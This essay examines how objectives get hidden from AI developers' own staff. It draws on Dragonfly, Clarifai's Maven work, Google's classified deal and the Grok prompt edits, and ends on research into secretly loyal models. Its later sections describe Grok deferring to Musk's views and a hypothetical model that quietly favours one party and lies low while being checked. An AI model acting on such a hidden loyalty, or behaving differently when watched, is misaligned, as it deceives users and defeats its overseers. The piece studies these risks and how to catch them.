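# Hidden directives and internal secrecy in AI development teams

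## What does it mean to hide a system's objective from the people building it?

Different people collect the data for a large AI system, train it, write the instructions that the finished product receives, test it and sell it, and few of them see the whole project. Internal secrecy means that some of these people know what the system is for, or what someone has told or trained it to do, and keep that from colleagues who work on it or review it. A well-known case is Dragonfly, a search engine for China that Google developed without telling most of its staff. Much of the recent research concerns models deliberately trained to serve an undisclosed party, a danger that is still largely hypothetical. Employers also keep many legitimate secrets from employees, so studying this subject requires a way to distinguish concealment from ordinary discretion.

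In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Ines works on the model that ranks hotels for a travel website. Another team maintains a program that scores the model's trial rankings, and training adjusts the model to raise the score. Ines sees the scores but not the formula, which adds a few points whenever hotels from one particular chain rank near the top, because the sales director promised the chain better placement. Over six months, she raises the average score by a tenth. Some of the gain comes from matching guests with hotels better and some from favoring the chain, but she cannot tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

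### Where an objective can sit

In ordinary software, a suspicious colleague could find a hidden objective by reading the program. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that this fails for AI because a modern model picks up its behaviour from patterns in very large datasets, not from explicit instructions written by developers. Ines's finished model contains no line saying "favour the chain". To find the objective, someone has to look at what went into the model, what text accompanies it in use, and what the company does with it.

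Some developers write a *model specification*, a document that states how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training. If the travel site had such a document, the favour to the chain might appear in it as a plain sentence that any employee could dispute, or the document might equally omit it. OpenAI says the public version of its specification may not include every detail, and Anthropic has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution.

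The *system prompt* is text that a company places before a user's messages to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who can edit it can change the product's behaviour immediately, without retraining the model. OpenAI distinguishes system messages, which it adds itself, from developer messages, which come from the business building an application on its model. It acknowledges that these businesses may not know that a system message exists or what it contains, and that end users may not know about either kind of message.

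*Training data* are the examples from which a model learns. Someone who wanted to help the hotel chain could delete bad reviews of its hotels from the data, and the change would not appear in the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a harmless example in which Richard Weiss, late in 2025, got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The constitution that Anthropic then published runs to more than 35,000 tokens (fragments of words), over ten times the length of the published prompt. Willison's account does not suggest that Anthropic had kept the document from its own staff, but a colleague who checked only the prompt would have missed it.

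Ines's employer put a bonus for one client in the *reward signal*, the score that training pushes a model to raise. Such a bonus is easy to hide there because it is a single term in a long formula, and the people who tune the model can do their work with only the resulting number.

Finally, the objective can be the use for which the company sells the product. That use is set out in a contract or sales plan, outside the system. A model that picks out faces in a crowd can be used to count visitors to a stadium or to follow dissidents, and an engineer could inspect every file in the project without learning which the customer wants.

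That last case calls for a separate term. A *hidden purpose* is an intended use or customer that someone keeps from people working on the system. A *hidden directive* is an instruction or objective that someone gives the system without telling colleagues who build, review or answer for it. Ines faces a hidden directive, although the site's purpose, selling hotel rooms, is open. The engineers of the face-recognition model may face a hidden purpose but no hidden directive. A directive leaves evidence in the prompt, the data, the reward or the model, which someone with enough access can examine. A hidden purpose may leave no evidence in any of these, in which case someone has to ask the people who signed the contract.

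A *secret loyalty* is one kind of hidden directive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as a case where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. A loyalty that the whole staff knew about but no customer did would still be secret under this definition. The actor is called the *principal*, and the hotel chain would count as one. (Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for anyone whose instructions its model should give weight to.) The conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a directive written into a model specification, which public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to address.

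### Who hides it, from whom, and with whose approval

Cases with the same technical content can differ a great deal in seriousness, and most of the difference comes from the people involved.

A single employee can hide an objective by slipping a sentence into a prompt or a file into a dataset, but then has to get it past everybody else with access. Banerjee and Aarne count such insiders among the main threats to AI systems, alongside hostile states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. A project's leaders have an easier time, because they can divide the work so that nobody below them sees the whole objective. A chief executive may also be able to choose who reviews the work. For this reason, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, argues that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, above all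 once they have replaced employees with AI systems that obey only them. That scenario is hypothetical and requires more automation than companies have achieved. Even without it, the more senior the person hiding an objective, the fewer colleagues are in a position to catch it. A customer may also hide a system's purpose, even from the executives who took the order.

It also matters who is kept in the dark. Hiding an objective from co-workers, as the travel site does with Ines, denies them the chance to refuse the work or complain about it. Hiding it from *internal review* (checks by people in the company who are not in charge of the project, such as privacy, security or safety teams and the board) shuts out the people whose job is to complain. The number of people who know is therefore a poor measure of how bad the secrecy is. A project where two hundred engineers know the objective but the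 privacy team does not may be worse than one where only five people know it, including the privacy lead. Hiding it from the board is worse still if the chief executive does it, since few others inside the company can overrule a chief executive.

The remaining question is whether anyone entitled to approve the objective did so, which is easier to settle if the company has written down its procedure. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the specification or propose changes, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Askell and colleagues similarly write that authority over Claude belongs to Anthropic's "official processes", and that an individual or group inside the company that tries to bypass them in deciding how to train or deploy the model has no legitimate claim to its cooperation.

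An approval is worth little if the person who gives it is also the person who wants the objective hidden. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, but only a handful of senior staff do so: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of scaling policies, and safety and security committees. Anthropic seems to see the problem. Askell and colleagues mention internal mechanisms intended to stop the company's own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and they hope to strengthen them.

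### Telling concealment from confidentiality

AI companies have ordinary reasons to restrict what their staff know, and doing so is not suspicious in itself. *Compartmentalisation* divides a project so that each person learns only the part their work requires, and the *need-to-know* rule sends information only to people whose task requires it. Information security treats confidentiality, the protection of secrets, and integrity, the protection of systems from tampering, as separate goals. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as its freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A company can protect confidentiality very well and integrity badly, because the restrictions that keep a rival from learning the training recipe also keep a colleague from noticing what somebody added to it.

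A workable test is whether someone with the duty and the power to object knows the full objective. The duty matters because some people merely happen to know, such as the programmer who typed in the hotel bonus and had no reason to think it was his business. The power matters because a junior reviewer's objection can be filed and ignored. The person must also know the full objective, so a briefing that describes the ranking model as "optimised for customer satisfaction and partner value" is not enough, because it leaves the reader to guess at the chain. On the facts given, the travel site fails the test, because the sales director knows about the bonus but has a strong incentive not to object, and no reviewer has heard of it.

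Suppose the head of consumer compliance had read the formula and allowed it. Ines would know no more than before, and the bonus would still be a hidden directive to her. But the company would have kept its check, and withholding the formula from her would be ordinary confidentiality. Travellers might still have reason to feel cheated, since the test concerns what happens inside an organisation and doesn't show whether it treats the public honestly. That requires promises to the public, such as OpenAI's commitment, under the heading "No other objectives", to optimise its models' responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue.

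Secrecy about an unreleased product usually passes this test. Staff in other departments know nothing about the product, perhaps for years, but the lawyers, the security team and the safety reviewers have the plans. The secrecy no longer passes if the plans change and the reviewers still have the old version.

A classified contract is a harder case. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks. Secrecy law may forbid a company to tell most of its engineers what the customer does with a model, and the engineers may know and accept this. The arrangement passes if at least one reviewer holds the necessary clearance, knows the intended use and can refuse it on the company's behalf. It fails if the only people with clearance are those who negotiated the deal, even if the secrecy is lawful. In an intermediate case, nobody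 at the company knows the use, but the customer's own inspectors or legislators do. They are then responsible for objecting, but on behalf of the state, and the developer is answering for a product whose purpose it does not know. That seems a partial pass at best.

An unreviewed prompt edit seems trivial beside the classified project, but it also fails the test. For example, an employee might add a line telling a chatbot to go easy on a particular company. Dozens of colleagues could open the file and read it, which makes the edit less secret than almost anything in the classified project, but it fails because nobody with the duty to object knows about it. The employee has hidden something if they labelled the change "formatting fix", but has only broken a procedure if they logged it honestly and skipped the review out of haste. The test can show that a check was missing, but proving intent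 takes further evidence.

Having access to an objective is also different from knowing it, and the gap is widening. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI agents that now generate and filter training data and supply reward signals, work that people used to do. By their account, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. An objective could sit in records that all reviewers can open but none has read, in which case the test fails without anyone intending it.

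Askell and colleagues treat secrecy as a frequent but not infallible sign that a process is unfair or that someone wants to avoid accountability. That is about right. Secrecy is a reason to ask who knows about the objective, and our judgment of the secrecy should depend mostly on the answer.

### Objectives that nobody is hiding

All of this assumes that somebody knows the objective, but models also acquire tendencies that no one chose. The travel site's rankings might come out much the same with an honest formula and no deal with the chain, if the chain had advertised heavily for years and so dominated the past bookings the model learned from. The fault would still need repair, but no one would be hiding it.

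Such faults are common. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its specification: training lags behind revisions of the text, sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it, cannot cover every situation, and can produce the right answers for reasons that lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. In OpenAI's evaluation suite for the specification, overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. These shortfalls from the published aim are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had a different aim in mind. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that training may unintentionally give Claude flawed values.

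Observers often cannot tell from a system's behaviour alone whether its developers intended that behaviour. When xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, the company called this unintended. An outsider who saw only the answers could not have known whether that was true, but could settle the question by learning who wrote the reward or the prompt, who chose the data, and what those people knew at the time.

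An accidental bias can also become a hidden objective later. If the travel site's sales director notices that the model happens to favor the chain, doesn't tell the engineers or the reviewers, and starts charging the chain for it, then the director is hiding an objective from that day on, even though no one deliberately put it in the model.

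## When have companies hidden a system's purpose from their own staff?

The travel site is invented, but companies have kept the purposes of real systems from their own employees. Google did so with a search engine for China in 2017 and 2018, and Clarifai, a small image-recognition company, did so with a Pentagon contract for at least some months. In 2026 Google signed an agreement for classified military work under which the company itself may be unable to see how the customer uses its models. All three cases involve a hidden purpose, and the disputes are about who learned what the system was for and how late. Nobody has accused either company of putting a directive into a model without its engineers' knowledge.

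### Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search service in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over government censorship and the hacking of activists' email accounts. In 2016 a few executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a return. Engineers joined early in 2017 to build a prototype under the code name Dragonfly. They designed a phone app that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. The system would rely on a Chinese partner company with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai, where the authorities could easily access them.

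The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (November 2018) gives the fullest account of the secrecy, drawing on four people who worked on Dragonfly. They said Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff. Two said leaders often discussed the project only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper trail. Three said managers threatened to fire some team members if they broke the confidentiality rules, which covered conversations with other Google employees.

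Only one of the four, Yonatan Zunger, gave his name. Zunger, an engineer with fourteen years at Google, said that the teams within Dragonfly could communicate with each other only through the staff of Scott Beaumont, the company's head of operations in China, even about technical questions. He called this highly unusual. Google had run extremely confidential projects before, but the people working on them normally talked freely with one another and with senior leaders.

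Dragonfly may also have been kept secret from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had pushed for the withdrawal in 2010. In August 2018 he told employees that he had known nothing about the project until the press exposed it. But three sources said Beaumont had told the team that Brin had met senior Chinese officials and expressed a wish to return. Managers forbade the team to raise this with Brin directly. Two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them. Beaumont did not answer The Intercept's requests for comment.

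The most serious allegation concerns internal review. Legal, privacy and security teams have to review every new Google product before launch, and in January 2017 Zunger got the job of producing the privacy review. He said that Beaumont wanted it to be a formality. At one meeting, Beaumont heard that the reviewers planned to check whether the system could withstand hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether the system might lead users to give away information accidentally. As Zunger remembers it, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

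The six to eight privacy and security staff went ahead anyway and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that the Chinese state would expect Google to operate as part of its policing and surveillance apparatus, and that the company would have little or no legal means to resist government requests there, or even to tell users what happened to their data. Zunger meant to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders. The meeting was repeatedly postponed, and when it finally took place in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it. Zunger thought this was deliberate. He left Google that year for another job and does not know what became of the report.

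Dragonfly fails, in an unusual way, the test of whether someone with the duty and the power to object knows the full objective. Zunger had the duty and knew enough about the objective to describe its dangers in detail, but he lacked the power because he could not get his findings to the people who could stop the project.

Google disputed this account. In a CNET report reproduced in MacSurfer's *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*, a spokeswoman called Dragonfly exploratory and said that Google had consulted many privacy and security engineers. She said the project had never reached the full, final privacy review that any launch would have required. Heather Adkins, the company's director of security and privacy, wrote on Twitter that her work on Dragonfly had been positive and thoughtful and that she "saw no sidelining whatsoever."

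These denials conflict with Zunger's story less than they seem to. Google could have consulted many engineers and still left the people who wrote the privacy report out of one crucial meeting, and neither statement, as CNET quoted it, addressed that meeting. Adkins's denial is harder to dismiss because she was senior, spoke under her own name and had worked on the same questions. But The Intercept's other three sources independently backed Zunger's account of Beaumont's hostility to the review, so it seems likely that Beaumont resisted it. Zunger is still only inferring that someone kept him out of the June meeting on purpose.

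The point about the final review is weaker. In July 2018 Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, told the engineers to get Dragonfly ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and managers had given staff a launch window of January to April 2019. That October, Pichai called the project an experiment and said Google had not decided to launch it. That may be true, but in July the company was preparing to launch within nine months, and the privacy findings were already a year old.

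Google kept the project secret for more than eighteen months, until The Intercept disclosed it in August 2018. Employees protested, a handful resigned, and about 1,000 signed a letter asking for transparency and for a review process that included ordinary staff. In November, more than 300 signed a second letter, published jointly with Amnesty International, calling on Pichai to drop the project. American senators of both parties criticised it, and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it.

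The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*, which followed in December, reports that the decisive trouble came from a narrower dispute about data. To build a censored search engine, the engineers needed to know what people in China search for. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory whose search box passed queries to the local search engine Baidu. Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these queries and looked at the websites Google would have returned for them. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites China's internet filter blocked. This gave them a list of thousands of banned websites to remove from Dragonfly's results.

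Google's rules required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis of people's searches. The privacy team learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting in August. Its members confronted the executives, and after a series of discussions the engineers heard they could no longer use the data. They had to switch to Chinese-language queries from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people search for inside China. Several groups of engineers moved to other projects. Two anonymous sources said this had effectively ended the work. Google did not respond to The Intercept, but Pichai told Congress in December that the company had no plans "right now" to launch.

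The privacy team achieved with one complaint what it had not achieved with its long report, perhaps because this time the engineers had broken a specific rule to get data that the project could hardly do without. But the team knew about the violation only because of the leak, and it complained in the middle of a public scandal. Sources told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash had helped to force executives to shelve the plan. Nobody outside Google can say how much the internal complaint would have achieved alone.

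### Clarifai and Project Maven

Dragonfly's engineers at least knew they were building a censored search engine, but it is unclear whether everyone on Clarifai's project knew what they were building.

Clarifai sold image-recognition software that websites used to catch nudity and doctors used to spot disease. In 2017 the company won a government contract, reportedly worth millions of dollars. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a 2019 report by the American broadcaster NPR, is the main account of what followed. The people assigned to the contract worked at first in a windowless room with covered glass doors. Liz O'Sullivan, who had recently joined and whose job included explaining the product to customers, used to walk past and wonder what they were doing.

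Clarifai employees worked on Project Maven, which the Department of Defense had set up in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, at first in the campaign against the Islamic State group. Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's founder and chief executive, told NPR that the contract required secrecy but that everyone working directly on the project knew what it was about. He said that before anyone wrote any code, he had briefed each person he asked to take part. One employee who worked directly on the project, and who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, told NPR that many of the people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for.

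Both accounts may be true. An engineer who hears that the government wants software to find objects in aerial images has been briefed, but may still not know whether an analyst will use the results to count trucks or to choose targets. Former employees also said that information came out gradually over the following months, and that people on the project then received an email with some details, including a brief reference to Project Maven. That fits the anonymous employee's version slightly better, since a fully briefed team should not have needed the email, though it may have been only a written record of what they had already heard. The text of the original briefing would settle the question, but Clarifai has not published it.

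The secrecy had lifted by June 2018, when Zeiler explained in a blog post why the company was doing military work. Many employees were comfortable with the work. Others resented the secrecy, and some found the work itself troubling. By then O'Sullivan was asking how far the technology would go. Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, reports that after talking with friends and colleagues, O'Sullivan came to see that it could end up in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

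On 16 January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to Zeiler on behalf of a group of employees and sent the letter to the whole staff. She asked whether Clarifai would tell employees who its customers were, whether it would vet how customers used the product, and whether it cared if people got hurt. About a week later Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably find its way into autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day. Zeiler does not deny the remark. He told NPR that Clarifai would not build missiles itself, that countries such as China were already doing this kind of work, and that more accurate systems would save both soldiers and civilians. Neither he nor the company responded when the Associated Press later asked for comment.

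This case is much milder than Dragonfly. There is no report that Clarifai shut out reviewers or threatened anyone with dismissal, and the chief executive answered when an employee asked a direct question in front of her colleagues. She could then decide whether to leave, knowing what the software was for. The remaining complaint is that some of the people who built it may have started work before they could make that choice.

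### Google's classified work in 2026

Google had worked on Maven too. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least twelve resigned. Google let the contract lapse in March 2019 and adopted AI principles promising not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted those promises in February 2025. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes the company's return to defence work. Google received a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, and in March 2026 it released AI agents for the department's three million staff to use on unclassified systems. By then Google and the Pentagon were also discussing classified systems.

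On 27 April 2026, more than 580 employees (over 600 in later counts) sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. More than twenty of them were directors or vice presidents, and about a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Classified networks are *air-gapped*, meaning that they have no connection to the public internet, and therefore none to Google's own systems. The company cannot see what users ask the model there, what it answers or what anyone does with the answers. The signatories concluded from this that Google could avoid responsibility for harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, since otherwise such uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

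This argument overlooks that a developer can restrict a model without monitoring it, by training it to refuse certain requests or attaching filters before handing it over. OpenAI had said it would rely on such technical safeguards in its own Pentagon agreement. But Google's contract makes this objection hard to use.

Google signed that contract within hours of the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for any lawful governmental purpose. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes terms under which the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google gets no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that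 "should not" creates no obligation Google could enforce. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. If he is right, Google employees may have to loosen a model's restrictions for a purpose they are not allowed to know.

Google did not announce the signing to its staff, who learned of it from news stories shared in group chats, Transformer reported. The closest it came was a note in that Monday's internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention an agreement. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's main AI unit, gives a first-hand account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He had spent months trying to prevent the deal, and throughout March senior managers had told him that the company would not sign on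 such terms. At 11:45 at night, he learned from a group on the messaging app Signal that it had. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Transformer of similar assurances, but this could be Turner himself, so the two reports may not be independent.

A week later, many staff still had not heard about the deal, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune anonymously. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports the researcher's view that Google had made the deal "in the dark". Management did circulate a memo saying that the company "proudly" works with the American military. The researcher said the closest thing to a response that staff received was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

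However, this deal was far less secret than Dragonfly. Journalists covered the negotiations as they happened, and hundreds of employees knew enough to write to the chief executive about them. On 1 May the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that Google had announced a year earlier that customers could run its Gemini models at the Top Secret level. Employees were unclear about the deal's existence for a few days, or a few weeks in some cases, but its eventual uses may stay hidden permanently.

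A few Google executives knew everything about Dragonfly, but in this case there may be nobody at the company who does. Turner argues that this undermines Google's own standard for such work, which he describes as asking whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, because nobody can weigh harms they never hear about. His argument is strong against any claim that Google keeps checking the uses after signing, but weaker against the decision to sign, since a company can judge in advance how far it trusts a customer and what the law would let that customer do.

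Turner also mentions a case in Google's favour, in which the company stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. The reviewers could presumably see from the bid what the customer wanted, which they could not see from a licence for any lawful purpose.

Google has said little in its defence. It told Business Insider that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract, and it did not respond to Fortune before publication. In October it told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including checks against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns safely. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces this reply and much of the BBC's report. In that reply, Google did not say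 what it can observe on a classified network. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned that month, told the BBC that the company "seems" to have limited visibility. He was right to be cautious, because the agreement could include some reporting back to Google that nobody has described in public.

The protest has not changed the contract so far, though in 2018 a petition and a dozen resignations were enough. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported in May on a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Turner also left, as did Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner concedes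 that no public information ties Dean's departure to the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had signed the April letter, left in October.

### Concealment from headquarters

Staff can also keep a customer's purpose from their own management. Microsoft investigated a possible case but has not published a finding that it happened. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Three months earlier Microsoft had said it had no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. According to Arab News, which cites the Guardian, that statement relied on assurances from the company's staff in Israel, and executives in the United States had since begun to doubt them.

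That September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story and had cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He did not accuse any staff of withholding information. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft also examined whether its Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters. The head of that office left in May 2026. Microsoft's summary of the inquiry, published in June, does not mention his departure. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company did announce changes to how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The changes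 suggest that Microsoft saw a risk of divided loyalty, but they don't establish that anyone concealed anything.

### Motives and witnesses

The Dragonfly sources who talked to The Intercept thought the secrecy was aimed at their colleagues. One current employee said the leadership's "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". Zeiler said Clarifai kept its work secret because the contract required it. At Google in 2026, the use of the models is secret because the government classifies it.

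The last two reasons are more respectable than the first, but they explain less than they appear to. A secrecy clause might oblige Clarifai to cover the glass doors, but it would not normally require the company to leave the staff working behind them unsure what they were building. Classification hides what the Pentagon does with Gemini, but it cannot explain why Google did not tell its employees that it had signed the deal, because the department itself published that fact four days later. Google may have had an ordinary reason, such as an agreement to let the customer announce the deal first, or a less innocent one. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven (and is not the Fortune reporter), said that the company learned from that episode to crack down on internal communication, and that it closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. This is her interpretation of management's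 intentions, and Google has not given its own account.

Most of the evidence about motives comes from a few sources, most of them anonymous. For Dragonfly, it comes from one former employee and three anonymous current ones. The claim that some people on Clarifai's project did not understand its purpose comes from a single anonymous source. People who are content with a secret project rarely contact reporters, so the accounts come disproportionately from those who objected. Some sources feared retaliation, and Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, so the anonymity is not in itself suspicious. But readers cannot judge how much each anonymous source was in a position to know.

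The documents are firmer evidence, especially the wording of the 2026 contract and the employees' letter. They establish what Google agreed to and what its staff had warned about, but not why management kept quiet. These are also only the cases that became public. Several hundred people knew about Dragonfly, yet it stayed secret for a year and a half, so a smaller project at a less closely watched company could well have stayed secret for longer.

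## How can an instruction or loyalty enter a model without colleagues knowing?

People at Google and Clarifai argued over what a system was for, while the dispute at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was over what somebody had told the system to do. Twice in 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. That July, a new version of Grok turned out to be looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, which xAI says nobody intended. These are well-documented cases of a possible hidden directive in a widely used product. Some researchers fear a much more serious case, in which a model is trained to serve one person and most of the company builds and sells it without knowing.

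### The two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, several users of X noticed a new instruction in the chatbot's system prompt, which xAI let users read: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that the company removed the line once people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

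Babuschkin added that the system was working as it should and that he was glad the prompts were open. The openness did work, but by his own account users caught the edit, not colleagues. One employee had been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's founder without needing anyone else's approval.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented this first, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. Two days later, xAI issued a statement, which appears in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m.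 Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated its "internal policies and core values" and bypassed its review process. The company did not say who made the change, why, or what happened to them afterwards.

This time people found the change through Grok's answers rather than by reading the prompt. Grok itself produced the wording that then circulated, which makes it weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible set of instructions whether or not it has received them. Its replies also contradicted each other. In several it wrote that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. The Decoder reports that X appears to have systematically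 deleted the relevant replies, so part of the public evidence is gone.

The edit may also have had effects its author did not intend. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The circulating text included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder suggests that Grok applied this to a subject the author had not had in mind. xAI did not clarify at the time whether the edit and Grok's statement about the Holocaust were connected.

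The February edit protected Musk's reputation, and the May edit pushed a claim that he had repeatedly amplified, so people wondered whether he had asked for them. No evidence has emerged that he did. An employee who knows the founder's opinions can try to please him without being told to, which would fit Babuschkin's description of the February edit. But only the company has said that Musk played no part in the February edit, and it has said nothing about the person behind the May edit.

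xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every alteration. It also promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. Published prompts only help with instructions that are in the prompt, however. In tests that April, Grok had no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, as it once did, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers that the company may also have been steering Grok by other means, such as further training. There are duller explanations, for example an ordinary update to the model or different search results on the day, and the tests cannot rule them out. When someone asked xAI to be open about these other means too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

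### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within two days users had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying $22.50 for a month's access and reproducing the behaviour at the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. The behaviour surprised some experts, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, which carried an Associated Press report.

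Grok's official prompt did not tell it to search for Musk's views, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) pointed out. According to an xAI statement reproduced by Willison (2025), when a user asks what Grok thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions but, identifying itself as xAI's Grok 4, looks up what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements, Musk's in particular. xAI then said that the searches had stopped, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

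The new prompt also included the remark that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This suggests that xAI traced the habit to the trained model, in which case the published prompt could not have revealed it. xAI's explanation is plausible, and someone who secretly wanted Grok to defer to Musk would be unlikely to choose a method that users could watch. But someone could have rewarded Musk-friendly answers during training without foreseeing the searches, which would then be a visible side effect of a real directive. It is not established that anyone inserted the habit deliberately, because outsiders have not seen the training data or reward signal that would settle the question.

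*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* evidently refers to this episode when it describes a deployed model found to "systematically consult" one individual's views before answering some political questions. "Systematically" is rather strong, since Willison saw this happen only "sometimes".

### Loyalties and backdoors

None of the Grok episodes clearly counts as a secret loyalty, which must be both deliberate and undisclosed. The February edit was intentional and shielded two named men, but users could read the prompt that contained it. The May edit promoted a political claim, and it is hard to say whose interests that served. There is no proof of intent in the Grok 4 case.

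Secret loyalties differ in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. Suppose the hotel chain from the travel-site example had a loyal model. At the narrow end of both scales, the model would put the chain first whenever a customer searched for one particular city, and do nothing else for it. A model could also be active in every conversation but restricted to one act, such as leaving the chain's bad reviews out of its summaries. Or it could become active only when the chain's name came up in a business negotiation, and then use whatever means it judged best. At the broad end of both scales, the model would look for ways to help the chain in everything it did. It might recommend the chain to a traveller, give a rival's manager slightly bad advice, and do nothing for weeks if it thought someone was checking.

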